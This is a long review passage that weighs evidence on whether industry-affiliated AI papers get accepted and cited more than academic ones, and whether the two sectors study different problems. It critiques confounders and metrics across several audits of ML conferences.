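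Any influence on borderline decisions now affects more papers. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, report that the number of papers reviewed at ICLR grew eightfold between 2023 and 2027. Fewer papers received clearly high scores, and more scored near the cutoff, where ordinary differences of opinion between reviewers decide the outcome.

### Topic

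Company researchers could have a higher acceptance rate simply because they work on topics that do well in review, which would make topic a confounder. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared the 146 topics with enough papers. Acceptance ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The average was 30.4%.

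Some of that range is due to chance, since the highest and lowest of 146 rates will always look extreme. But 19 topics still differed significantly from the average after the strictest correction for multiple tests. Such differences are enough to create an apparent advantage for companies. For example, a conference with two topics might accept 40% of papers on one and 25% on the other. If companies sent 60% of their papers to the first topic and universities sent 30%, companies would have an overall acceptance rate of 34% and universities 29.5%, even though their papers were equally likely to be accepted within each topic.

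Comparing papers with equal scores does not remove the problem. Among papers with an average score near 5, Xu and colleagues found acceptance rates of about 53% in the five most successful topics and 7% in the five least successful. The team picked out these extremes after seeing the results, and each topic had only about 70 to 85 papers. The median gap between two topics at that score in 2026 was about 6 percentage points, which is still more than twice the 2026 prestige gap.

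A topic's acceptance rate can also change from year to year. The rate for papers on test-time scaling, which means giving a model more computation when it answers a question, fell from 56% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, while submissions rose from 34 to 323. A company that moved into the subject early would have looked unusually successful in 2025, and less so in 2026.

The studies that compare papers with equal scores differ in how they account for topic. Chen and colleagues matched papers on topic, and Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for field, though their fields may be broader than the topics that Xu and colleagues used. Tran and colleagues' model for companies did not include topic. If Microsoft's 2020 submissions were concentrated in subjects with low acceptance rates, that could explain some of its penalty.

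A study of favouritism should adjust for topic, because an area chair who accepts many papers on a popular subject is not favouring the companies that work on it. But adjusting is wrong for a study of whether company researchers have an easier time getting published, because the freedom to choose a popular subject may be part of their advantage.

### Computing power

Companies can also run larger experiments, which may impress reviewers more. This could explain a company advantage only if company papers use more computing power and papers that use more are more likely to be accepted. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines both conditions for papers on foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks, at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024.

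One study compared accepted papers with 613 ICLR submissions that their authors had withdrawn or area chairs had rejected. On average, the unsuccessful papers used fewer graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which researchers train and run models, and less total computing power, but the distributions for the two groups were very similar. The averages are a poor guide because a few enormous projects dominate them. The accepted papers used a mean of 46 GPUs but a median of four.

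Hao and colleagues also write that greater access to GPUs correlates with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences. Only ICLR releases its rejected papers, as they note, so their data cannot support this claim for the other seven.

The ICLR comparison is also fragile because most papers do not report their computing power, and only about one in six gives the number of GPUs used. If the 613 unsuccessful papers were typical, about 100 of them would have had a usable figure. The published figures also tend to be too low. For 140 papers, the team compared the published number with the first author's survey answer, and 46% of the answers were higher.

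The team found no strong difference in GPU use between academic and industry papers, but companies dominated the projects that used the most total computing power. Any advantage from computing power is therefore likely concentrated in a few very large company projects. It probably wouldn't explain much about the typical industry paper, which often has university co-authors and may use no more hardware than an academic one.

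Computing resources raise the same question as topic. If reviewers reward a larger experiment because it gives stronger evidence, the company has a real advantage, but not because of favouritism. If they reward scale alone, authors with small budgets have a legitimate complaint, even if the reviewers never know who wrote the paper.

### Comparing the two groups directly

Most of these studies compare famous authors, top-ranked institutions or a few named companies with everyone else. A direct test would compare all of a conference's submissions that have a company author with those that are purely academic. Recent ICLR records contain most of the necessary data. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), a study of how authors' visible reputations affect ratings, collected all 19,814 submissions to ICLR 2026 and looked up each author's institution. Of these, 13,726 received a final decision. If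 around 40% of them had a company author, as at the leading conferences in recent years, the raw difference in acceptance rates would be accurate to within about two percentage points.

Even the raw acceptance rate would need care, because authors withdrew 5,063 papers after review. *Certification under Cheap Generation* reports that about 39% of the papers with a decision were accepted. Those accepted papers were only about 29% of all the papers that reviewers had scored. If companies and universities withdraw papers at different rates, a comparison that ignores withdrawals will mislead. Suppose each group submits 100 papers and has 30 accepted, but company authors withdraw 40 and academics withdraw 20. Among the papers with a decision, the company rate would be 50% and the academic rate 37.5%, although both groups had the same share of their submissions accepted.

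*Who Pays for Open Review?* may also misclassify some papers because it recorded each author's current institution, which may not be where the author did the work. If a doctoral student submitted a paper and then joined a company, a purely academic paper would be counted as industry-affiliated. If companies tend to hire students whose papers have just been accepted, this error would make industry papers look more successful than they were. The affiliations printed on accepted papers would correct the error for those papers. Rejected ICLR papers usually stay anonymous in the PDF, so their authors' employment histories would have to come from the dated entries in their profiles on the reviewing site.

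## Are industry papers cited more, and does the tie explain it?

Papers with industry ties are cited more in almost every large audit. For a typical paper, the gap is usually a factor of two or less, and the much larger gaps in some averages come from a handful of famous papers. Larger teams, more established authors and differences between fields explain about a third of the citation gap between mixed academic-industry papers and purely academic ones. Company resources, widely used tools, reputation, hiring and choice of topic could all contribute to the rest, but their effects cannot be separated using the existing audits.

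Researchers cite a paper because they build on it, use its software, compare their own system with it or disagree with it. A citation count therefore measures attention better than quality. Most papers get a few citations and a small number get thousands, so the mean can be many times the median.

### The size of the gap

Gnewuch and Ruas grouped 49,811 conference papers by the funders that Scopus recorded.

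| Recorded funder | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The median citation count for industry-funded papers is about twice that for papers with public or non-profit money, and nearly nine times that for papers with no recorded funder. The twofold gap is more informative because it compares two funded groups. Any grant pays for people and equipment, and reviewers have usually approved the project before the money arrives, so we would expect funded papers to be cited more than unfunded ones even if no company funded any of them. The group with no recorded funder is also mixed, since it can include papers by company staff.

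The groups may also differ in age. The table's caption says the papers come from the last five years, but the abstract gives 1998 to 2022 for the same total. If the longer period is right, the industry-funded papers are newer on average, because company funding was rare before 2016, and they have had less time to collect citations. The means also imply a total of about 6.7 million citations, whereas the abstract reports about 2.3 million. Gnewuch and Ruas do not explain the discrepancy, so the ratios between groups are safer to use than the counts.

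Hagendorff and Meding compared papers by affiliation instead of funder and allowed for age. They fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary far more than chance alone would produce, to the citations that 10,616 NeurIPS, CVPR and ICML papers had received by March 2020. The predictors were each paper's year, conference and type of affiliation. Relative to purely academic papers, the coefficient was 0.985 for industry-only papers and 0.545 for mixed ones.

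Hagendorff and Meding's model predicts the logarithm of the expected citation count, so raising e to the power of such a coefficient gives a ratio, although they write that it has no direct interpretation. Industry-only papers had e^0.985, or about 2.7 times, the expected citations of academic papers from the same year and conference (95% range 2.4 to 3.0). Mixed papers had about 1.7 times as many (1.6 to 1.9). Papers from each later year had fewer than half the citations of those from the year before, which confirms how much age matters.

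Chow and Poon, then students at the University of Hong Kong, used a measure less sensitive to both age and extreme counts in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*. They counted the citations that 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 received in their first five years, then estimated the chance of a paper reaching the top tenth for its year. A paper with 20,000 citations counts no more than any other in the top tenth. The chance was 9.4% for academic papers, 15.4% for mixed papers and 19.3% for industry-only papers.

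These percentages are adjusted estimates, but Chow and Poon's post does not list the features they adjusted for, so we can't tell whether the twofold advantage would remain under the controls that other researchers have used.

### How a few papers drive the averages

The largest reported gap comes from Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*. They collected about 77,000 AI papers published in journals or at conferences since 2012. Industry-only papers averaged 83.6 citations, mixed papers 70, and purely academic papers about 17, but most papers in each group had fewer than ten.

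Google wrote about one in seven of the industry-only papers and received more than half of their citations. One Google paper, which introduced the language model BERT in 2018, had over 15,000 citations, about a fifth of the company's total. When Färber and Tampakis left out Google, the mean citation count for industry-only papers fell to 41.3. It fell to 24.3 when they left out the three companies that published the most, and the median was then 4, compared with about 3 for academic papers.

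They also used a percentile score that limits the effect of famous papers. Papers in the bottom half of the citation ranking score 1, the next quarter score 2, and the score rises in steps to 6 for the top 1%. A random group of papers would average 1.91. Academic papers averaged almost exactly that, industry-only papers averaged 2.34, and mixed papers averaged 2.67. Industry papers therefore have an advantage on this measure too, but it is far from fivefold.

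Färber and Tampakis repeated the analysis for papers from five major AI conferences and for electrical engineering, a field they chose for comparison.

| Papers | Purely academic | Mixed | Industry-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five AI conferences, mean | 24.3 | 37.6 | 80.1 |
| Five AI conferences, median | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Electrical engineering, mean | 8.3 | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| Electrical engineering, median | 2 | 3 | 2 |

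At the AI conferences, industry-only papers have a mean of 80 citations, more than three times the academic mean, but the medians are the same. One company paper with 13,138 citations accounts for about 11 of those 80. The most famous academic paper has 42,481 citations but adds only about 2 to the academic mean, because there are 16 times as many academic papers.

The Brazilian conference BRACIS is a more extreme case. Among papers at least three years old, Almeida and colleagues found that the 40 with a company author averaged 30.0 citations and the other 654 averaged 7.5, but the median was 4 in both groups. BERTimbau, a version of BERT for Brazilian Portuguese that a start-up and two universities published in 2020, received 1,008 of the roughly 1,200 citations in the industry group. The other 39 papers in that group average about 4.9, below the 7.5 for papers without a company author.

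Almeida and colleagues also ran a Mann-Whitney test, which compares papers by rank, so the most-cited paper's margin over the others doesn't affect the result. They found no sign of a difference (p = 0.78), but with only 40 industry papers, the test could easily miss a moderate advantage. One of them also co-wrote BERTimbau, and several work for a company whose papers are in the data, so they had some interest in reporting the fourfold gap as a success for industry. They concluded instead that company co-authorship did not predict citations.

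Papers like BERT belong in any account of how much companies influence the field, because thousands of researchers used them, but they are a poor guide to what an academic team could expect from adding a company co-author.

### The Citation Preference Ratio

Gnewuch and Ruas also introduced a measure of their own, the Citation Preference Ratio (CPR). It compares the citations that AI papers give to one type of funding with the number we would expect if citations simply followed the supply of papers:

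CPR(*f*) = citations to papers of funding type *f* ÷ expected citations to *f*

expected citations to *f* = all citations × (papers of type *f* ÷ all papers)

Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, companies funded 100 of them, and all the papers together receive 20,000 citations. Industry-funded papers are a tenth of the total, so we would expect them to get 2,000 citations. If they get 3,000, their CPR is 1.5.

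The CPR formula simplifies to a group's mean citations per paper divided by the mean for all papers, so a few highly cited papers can push it well above 1. The name is also a little misleading, since authors may cite a paper because they find it useful, without preferring its funder.

The CPR for industry-funded papers rose from 2019 and passed 1 in 2021. The CPR for unfunded papers fell from 2019 but stayed above the industry figure until 2022, while the CPR for papers with public or non-profit funding remained low. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the table of citations, in which unfunded papers are cited least by a wide margin. Applying the CPR formula to the means in that table would give about 2.3 for industry-funded papers, 1.3 for other funded papers and 0.4 for unfunded ones. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that AI papers also cite much older work, which often has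 no recorded funder.

Timing could also explain part of the rise after 2020. Authors most often cite papers that are about two years old, and industry's share of new papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. If authors in 2022 cited only papers from 2020 and had no preference for or against industry-funded papers, those papers would get 11% of the citations while making up 9% of the 2022 supply, a CPR of about 1.2. The formula does not specify which years' papers count as the supply, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

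### Two figures that need correcting

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. They calculated each percentage by dividing the group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. This citation threshold rises as a group gets larger, so the division favours small groups.

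For example, suppose the most cited of 100 papers has 100 citations, the second has 50, the third has 33, and so on, each count being 100 divided by the paper's rank. The tenth paper has 10 citations, so the h-index is 10, or 10% of the number of papers. If we combine four such groups, each contributes five papers with at least 20 citations, making 20 in all. The combined h-index is therefore 20, only 5% of the 400 papers, although no paper's citations have changed.

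In this example the h-index grows with the square root of the number of papers. If the same holds for AI papers, a group with industry's citation pattern but 25,190 papers would have an h-index of:

570 × √(25,190 ÷ 4,801) ≈ 1,306

That is about 5.2% of its papers, compared with the 3.5% that Gnewuch and Ruas found for papers with public or non-profit funding (which they rounded up to 4%). Most of the apparent threefold gap therefore comes from group size. Unfunded papers would show about 5.8% if they followed industry's pattern, but they show 1.9%, so their disadvantage goes well beyond the effect of group size.

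Real citation counts may not follow the square-root rule exactly. If highly cited papers were rarer than in the example, the h-index would grow more slowly and the expected 5.2% would be lower still. Under the square-root rule, squaring the h-index and dividing by the number of papers removes the effect of size. The result is 2.1 times as high for industry-funded papers as for other funded papers, which is close to the ratio of the medians, 86 and 44.

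Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance in citations. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which here is about 1.8%. They attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which checks whether groups have the same spread and does not produce a correlation. Because funding type has three categories with no natural order, the result would also depend on how they numbered the categories, and they do not explain the numbering.

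A figure of 1.8% is compatible with a twofold difference in medians. Citations within each group range from none to many thousands, so who funded a paper is a poor predictor of its citation count, even though the groups differ clearly on average.

### What controls change

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to adjust for differences between teams. It classifies papers from more than 50 AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 by whether their teams were academic, industry-only or mixed. Its main models cover 149,303 papers and predict the logarithm of the citations each one received in its first three years, so that old and new papers have the same amount of time to be cited.

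Liang and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which give each type of team an offset that the model adds to its prediction after allowing for the paper's other features. The difference between two offsets is the citation gap between those types of team. They began with team type alone and then added team size, the authors' seniority and the field. The table shows the gaps, calculated from the offsets they report.

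| What the model allows for | Mixed minus academic | Industry-only minus academic |
|---|---|---|
| Team type only | 0.488 | 0.263 |
| Also team size | 0.409 | 0.197 |
| Also authors' academic age and h-index | 0.341 | 0.193 |
| Also field | 0.326 | 0.184 |

The mixed teams' lead shrinks by a third, and the industry-only teams' lead by roughly a third. Liang and colleagues do not give the base of their logarithms. If the logarithms are natural, mixed papers had about 63% more citations than academic papers before the adjustments and 39% more after them, while the industry-only lead fell from 30% to 20%. If they are base-10, mixed papers had about three times as many citations as academic papers before the adjustments and about twice as many after them.

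Team size and seniority account for nearly all of the reduction in the mixed teams' lead. Each additional author was associated with about 8% more citations, again assuming natural logarithms. That could be because bigger teams do more work, or because each author publicises the paper and cites it later. Liang and colleagues do not report removing self-citations, so these may explain some of the lead.

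The paper states at one point that the mixed teams' advantage "goes away" with controls for team size and field, but its own table shows that two thirds of the advantage remains. The discussion more accurately describes it as diminished.

A second set of models uses five-year citation counts for 112,630 papers. Adding the controls again shrinks the lead of mixed papers, from 0.458 to 0.272, but hardly changes the lead of industry-only papers (0.172 before and 0.176 after). These results are less trustworthy because the full model's coefficient for team size is 2.68, which would mean that each extra author multiplies citations by about 15. The numbers in that column are probably in the wrong rows.

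Simpler comparisons gave similar results. Among papers from 2015, those by industry-only teams were 74% more likely than academic papers to be in the top tenth after five years, close to the twofold difference in the Hong Kong data. Mixed teams still usually ranked first and academic teams last when Liang and colleagues separated teams by average h-index (high, medium or low) and when they examined each of five fields.

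The adjusted gap could overstate or understate what the tie contributes. These models leave out computing power and each paper's specific topic, so the remaining gap could still come from unmeasured differences. They also adjust for an author's h-index, which depends on her earlier citations. If she earned some of those while working with a company, the adjustment hides part of the effect of her company ties.

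### Whom industry papers cite

If industry papers mostly cited one another, that could explain part of their citation lead. Gnewuch and Ruas tested for this with a measure called Outgoing Relative Citational Prominence. It is the share of industry-funded papers' citations that went to other industry-funded papers, minus the average share that went to industry-funded papers across all three funding types. The result was 2 percentage points. Because the average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, their share was about 3 points higher than the average for the other two types.

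That is a small difference. By Gnewuch and Ruas's own measure, industry-funded work is the least insular of the three groups, although they describe it as more insular than unfunded work. Industry-funded papers devote the largest share of their references to industry-funded work, 15% in 2022. But that share grew in every group between 2018 and 2022, by 44% in papers with public or non-profit funding and by 41% in industry-funded ones.

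Liang and colleagues used author affiliations and reached a stronger conclusion, that industry teams form a "bubble" while academics read both literatures. They compared how often each type of team cites its own type with how often papers in general cite that type. Academics write most papers, however, so the overall rate is largely their own. If they write 80% of the papers, their difference from the overall rate can be only a fifth of their difference from everyone else. Even academics who strongly favored citing academic work would score close to zero, so this comparison exaggerates the contrast with industry.

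Industry-funded papers also cite slightly newer work. The papers they cite were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for other funded papers and 5.08 for unfunded ones, according to the table in Gnewuch and Ruas (their text gives 5.03 for the unfunded group). With so many papers, the differences are statistically clear, but they are only about seven weeks from other funded papers and three and a half months from unfunded ones. A slight tendency to work on newer topics would be enough to produce them. Neither measure suggests that industry's citation lead depends much on unusual citing habits.

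### Why industry papers might attract more citations

Companies have more computing power and private data than universities, and Färber and Tampakis regard both as likely causes of the gap. The timing supports this explanation, since in their data the three groups had nearly the same average citations in 2012, just as deep learning was taking off, and industry pulled ahead from 2013. They also cite a study by Hartmann and Henkel that found no clear difference between company and academic papers from 2004 to 2016. The absence of a gap in electrical engineering also fits the explanation, although different companies may publish there.

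Resources explain the citation counts of famous industry papers better than those of ordinary ones. The evidence on computing power in the previous section suggests that the typical industry paper does not use much more hardware than an academic one, so hardware is unlikely to explain industry's higher median. It could easily explain the citations to BERT, which few university groups could have trained at the time.

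Many of the most cited papers introduce something that other researchers use. Anyone who trains a model with PyTorch, a software library Meta created, may cite the PyTorch paper even if their research is unrelated to its ideas. Gnewuch and Ruas give PyTorch as an example of how companies gain citations by supplying the field's tools. BERTimbau is another example, and 41 other BRACIS papers cite it. Companies can pay engineers to build and maintain such tools, work that university careers seldom reward.

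But universities also produce widely used methods. A University of Toronto paper on dropout, a technique that stops neural networks from memorising their training data, had almost 20,000 citations in the data that Färber and Tampakis used. At BRACIS, papers that linked to public code or data had the same median number of citations as papers that did not. Tools can explain a few very highly cited industry papers, and therefore much of the gap in mean citations, but probably not a general citation advantage for industry papers.

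A company's name might attract readers after publication, when double-blind review no longer hides it. Färber and Tampakis measured online attention with a score that combines news stories, blog posts and social media mentions. Industry-only papers averaged 28.6, compared with about 12 for the other two groups, but all three groups had a median of 3. One of the 294 industry-only papers scored over 3,000, and without it their average would be about 18. Companies may be good at publicising a few papers, but high scores could also reflect genuine interest.

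Greater visibility seems to go with more citations. Almeida and colleagues report that at BRACIS, where most papers are behind a paywall, those with a free preprint had a median of 10 citations, compared with 4 for the rest. As with acceptance rates, though, authors may be posting their best papers. If fame alone explained the industry lead, we would also expect to see that lead before 2012, when IBM and Microsoft were already well known.

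Companies also hire and work with researchers who are already highly cited, which Hagendorff and Meding raise as a reason not to attribute the whole gap to company involvement. In Liang and colleagues' data, junior authors on industry-only papers had an average h-index of 5.4, against 3.2 on academic papers. Senior authors on mixed papers averaged about 32, against 23 on academic papers, and the senior academics on those mixed teams were nearly as highly cited as their company colleagues. It therefore appears that companies choose established academic partners, or that such academics find it easier to attract companies.

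Selection may not be the whole explanation. According to Färber and Tampakis, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that highly cited AI researchers were more likely to move to industry, and that their citations rose at first after the move. Comparing a person's papers before and after a move removes differences between people that do not change over time, but companies may hire people whose work is just becoming popular and whose citations would have risen anyway.

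Topic matters too, because some subjects have many more readers. In Liang and colleagues' full model, the advantage of computer vision papers over robotics papers was 0.257, compared with an industry-only advantage of 0.184. Adding field to the model changed the industry gap very little, but the five fields are too broad to separate fashionable topics from neglected ones within the same field. According to Färber and Tampakis's summary, Klinger and colleagues used finer topics and still found that preprints with a company author had more citations after allowing for topic, year and number of institutions.

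The 29,131 mixed papers in Liang and colleagues' collection offer the best clue to how these explanations compare. All of them have a company author, so a tie alone cannot explain differences among them. Papers whose first and last authors both worked for companies were the most likely to reach the top tenth for citations, and papers with academics in both positions were the least likely. The first author usually does most of the work and the last usually leads the project, so a company seems to make more difference when its own staff run the research than when it joins an academic project. That fits explanations based on company resources and staff better than one based on the company's name, which appears on all these papers. But Liang and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for topic or seniority, and companies may put their own people in charge of the projects they expect to attract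 the most attention.

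## Do industry and academic researchers work on different problems?

Papers with company authors concentrate on computer vision, NLP and machine learning, the areas that have gained most from large data sets and computing power, and they seem to cover a narrower range of topics than academic papers. The evidence is mixed on whether the two groups differ in how much they study ethics and social impact. The gap is widest in building leading models, where companies far outproduce universities, and academics use those models in most of their NLP papers. The reasons for these differences are less clear, because audits record what people published, not why they chose it.

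### Which subjects each side favours

Companies differ from one another as well as from universities. Abdalla and colleagues took the 30 companies with the most NLP papers and counted their papers on the 15 most common topics. They assigned topics with software that matches a paper's title and abstract to the Computer Science Ontology, a catalogue of research areas. On average, about 87% of the topics the software assigns are correct. Microsoft published on all 15 topics. SAP, which sells business software, wrote mainly about meaning, including how to tell which sense of an ambiguous word a writer intends. Salesforce concentrated on dialogue systems and Alphabet on machine translation.

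The team links the last two choices to the companies' products, since Salesforce's business depends on communication with customers and Alphabet runs Google Translate. The link is plausible, but the analysis has no academic comparison group. A large university might show the same concentration, because machine translation is one of the oldest subjects in NLP.

Färber and Tampakis compared the two sectors by matching about 310,000 keywords from AI papers published since 2012 to an expert-checked vocabulary that sorts terms into areas of AI. Papers with a company author supplied 7% of the keywords overall, so an area where they supplied more than 7% counts as a company priority. Their share was more than double the overall figure in computer vision, and it was also above average in ML and NLP. They supplied hardly any keywords in theoretical foundations, distributed AI (systems made of many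 interacting programs), or problem-solving and search, and few in expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge as rules. Their share in AI ethics was about 7%, so neither sector favoured it.

Company-funded papers show a similar but weaker pattern. Gnewuch and Ruas used Scopus's labels to classify the publications that papers cite by field. Ten fields received 77% of the citations in industry-funded papers, 75% in papers with public or non-profit funding, and 72% in unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers cited more linguistics, while those with public or non-profit funding leaned towards theory. The additional linguistics citations may simply reflect the mix of conferences, because NLP supplied 31% of industry-funded papers, more than any other area.

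Gnewuch and Ruas conclude that industry-funded research is less diverse, but the gap between the two funded groups is only two percentage points. The gap may also depend on their choice of ten fields, which appear to be the ones that industry-funded papers cite most. If so, industry-funded papers would look the most concentrated even if the other groups were equally concentrated on a slightly different ten.

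### Is industry research narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured the variety of topics in AI preprints on arXiv, about 90,000 of them according to Färber and Tampakis. They identified the topics with a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together. The variety of AI research had stagnated, and papers with a company author were less varied than the rest. Company researchers specialised in deep learning, which needs large amounts of data and computing power. They did less work on other AI methods, social and ethical implications, and applications such as health.

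Klinger and colleagues worry for economic reasons that research will neglect alternatives to deep learning. A technology can gain an early lead by luck and then become hard to replace even if it has serious flaws. Deep learning benefited from graphics processors that companies had developed for video games, and its success then attracted money that put it further ahead. Research on alternatives benefits everyone, but no single company gains enough from it to pay for it. Losing those alternatives could matter most in fields such as education, which have less data than advertising or media, and in medicine, where doctors and patients need to know how a system reached its answer.

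The same reasoning applies to universities. In one of the economic models that Klinger and colleagues cite, researchers in general have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even when society would benefit from more variety. An academic who wants citations and a job has reason to work on that technology whether or not a company is involved.

A later study reached a similar result with a different method. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) took 9,253 papers from Papers with Code, a website that links papers to their software. The papers covered computer vision, NLP, expert systems and classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. The OpenAlex database lists three topics for each paper, and Houssard measured their variety with Shannon entropy:

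*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of a group's papers on a given topic, and the sum runs over all topics. With four topics and base-2 logarithms, a group that divides its papers equally among them has an entropy of 2, while a group that puts 70% into one topic and 10% into each of the others has an entropy of about 1.36. Large groups tend to include more rare topics just because they have more papers, so Houssard repeatedly drew equal-sized random samples from the groups and averaged the results. Academic papers had the higher entropy in every area.

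Mixed teams resembled industry-only teams in the topics they combined. Houssard suggests that one company author is enough to shift a paper towards industry's interests. But academics may also team up with companies on subjects both were already studying, and we cannot tell which explanation is right by comparing finished papers.

Industry research could also cover a narrower range of topics because few companies publish. Färber and Tampakis found almost 4,000 universities in their data but only about 170 companies. A thousand papers from a few large laboratories will probably cover fewer topics than a thousand from several hundred small ones, whether the laboratories are in industry or academia. Houssard's resampling equalises the number of papers but not the number of employers. Comparing the companies with an equal number of large universities would show how much of the gap remains.

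### Do companies take up new subjects earlier?

Hagendorff and Meding searched their NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR papers from 2015 to 2019 for the words "adversarial" and "reinforcement". "Adversarial" appears in work on generative adversarial networks, in which two models train by competing, and on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. "Reinforcement" appears in work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The share of papers with these terms was 11.5 percentage points higher for industry-only papers than for purely academic ones (95% CI 5.4 to 17.7).

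Hagendorff and Meding judged from their charts that academia was about two years behind industry at ICML and NeurIPS. The abstract of their preprint states more generally that industry publishes on trending topics "on average two years earlier". The journal version's abstract says only that industry papers mention terms related to particular trending topics earlier, although the two-year estimate remains in the results.

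The cautious wording fits the evidence better. A gap of 11.5 points amounts to two years only if the academic share is rising by nearly six points a year. The search also covers the whole paper, including the reference list, so a paper that only cites work on reinforcement learning counts as mentioning it. Hagendorff and Meding chose the search words because the subjects had become popular, so the search would miss subjects that company researchers took up early but that came to nothing. The results are evidence that companies moved quickly into two successful areas, but not that they are better than academics at spotting them.

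### Ethics, safety and deployment

To test whether academics write more about the harms of technology than company employees do, Hagendorff and Meding searched papers for nine terms or parts of words, including "fairn", "accountab", "privacy", "security" and "ethic". The share of papers with at least one of them rose by 3.2 percentage points a year. The gap between academic and industry papers was only 3.1 points (95% CI 0.2 to 6.0), and in the journal version it was 2.6 points and no longer statistically significant. They conclude that academia is not ethically superior to industry.

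A word search is weak evidence of what papers are about. The fragment "transpar" matches a computer vision paper about transparent objects, and "security" matches a paper that thanks the Department of Homeland Security for a grant. A paper can also mention privacy once without being about privacy. This may be why Klinger and colleagues, who looked at papers' topics, found less work on ethics from companies. The Hagendorff and Meding data also leave out conferences devoted to these questions, such as FAccT.

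The most influential ML papers rarely discussed harm. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* analyzed, sentence by sentence, the main argumentative sections of 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. One paper discussed possible negative effects and one other mentioned them. Sixty-eight made no connection to any social need, while 96 presented performance as a strength. The share of papers with a company author rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods. Almost none of the papers discussed harm in either period, so the growth of industry can't have caused this.

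Social questions have become more prominent since then. According to *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), Movva and colleagues analysed 16,979 papers about large language models posted to arXiv between 2018 and 2023. The two fastest-growing subjects were the models' effects on society and how people interact with them. Industry wrote a disproportionate share of the most cited papers but tended to be less open about its models, data sets and methods, which makes it harder for outsiders to study the models' effects.

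*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares safety research at five companies and six universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 (about 12%) concern safety and reliability. The companies' safety research concentrates on what developers can do before releasing a model, such as testing and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended.

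Companies published fewer papers on generative AI than universities, but their papers were cited more on average. After adjusting for authorship, the audit counts 1,527 company papers, with an average of 78 citations, and 3,578 university papers, with an average of 22. Companies had an even larger lead in total citations of safety papers, but a few famous papers could account for much of that lead, as they do for other industry averages. The audit also covers only eleven institutions, too few to represent all of industry and academia.

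The companies' focus on the period before release is more interesting, because they are better placed to study what happens afterwards. They have records of how people use their products, which outsiders usually lack. But the topics companies publish on may not match what they study. A company could investigate users' complaints about its chatbot in detail and keep the findings private, especially if a regulator or a court might use them.

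### Who builds the leading models

Few academics can build a leading model, whatever their interests. Liang and colleagues used an existing list of 173 notable language and vision models. Each had at least 1,000 citations and the best performance of its time, was widely accepted by researchers, and was used in large projects. Academics still produced most of these models around 2012, but in 2022 industry teams produced 25 and academic teams produced two.

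The selection rules somewhat favour companies, because company papers attract more citations and companies run many of the large projects that use such models. But that is unlikely to explain a ratio of more than twelve to one. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites a separate estimate, by Ahmed and colleagues, that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The leading conclusion of the 2023 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, was "industry races ahead of academia".

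Cost is the obvious reason for industry and academic researchers to work on different problems. Aitken and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) costs well over $1.3 million. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion parameters.

### What academics borrow from companies

Academics can still use models they could not build. A pre-trained model has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, and researchers can adapt it to a particular task for much less money than building one. Aitken and colleagues read 100 papers, drawn at random from the 829 in the main proceedings of EMNLP 2022, to see what they depended on. Fifty were purely academic, 44 had a company author, and six had a non-profit author but no company author.

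They also recorded what each paper offered as its contribution. A paper could have more than one.

| Contribution | Purely academic (50 papers) | With a company author (44 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Best result so far on a standard test | 18 | 16 |
| Best result in a restricted setting, such as with few training examples | 18 | 17 |
| New data set | 10 | 16 |
| Analysis of how existing methods work | 11 | 5 |
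| New pre-trained model | 2 | 5 |
| New way of scoring systems | 1 | 5 |
| Ethics | 2 | 1 |

Industry and academic researchers competed for the best results about equally often. Industry papers more often introduced data sets and models, which are expensive to make, while academic papers more often analysed existing methods, which costs less. The pattern is plausible, but the samples are small and none of the differences is statistically significant.

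Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pre-trained model. The rate was 86% both for purely academic papers and for those with a company author. Aitken and colleagues traced each model back to its origin, so if a university had adapted a company's model, they also recorded the company's model. They report that nearly all the pre-trained models came from industry.

They then checked whether the models, data sets and earlier results that mattered most to each paper had company authors. Among cited works from 2022, most in every category had a company author. Only 13.3% of ACL Anthology papers from that year did, so they conclude that researchers cited industry work at least three times as often as one would expect.

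The comparison overstates the excess, because the 13.3% from Abdalla and colleagues counts Big Tech, whereas Aitken and colleagues labelled a cited work as industry if any author worked for a for-profit company. The figure closest to that definition is the 36% that Bosten and Kleinberg found for the main NLP venues in 2022. Against that baseline, just over half of citations going to industry work would be only about 1.4 times the expected rate.
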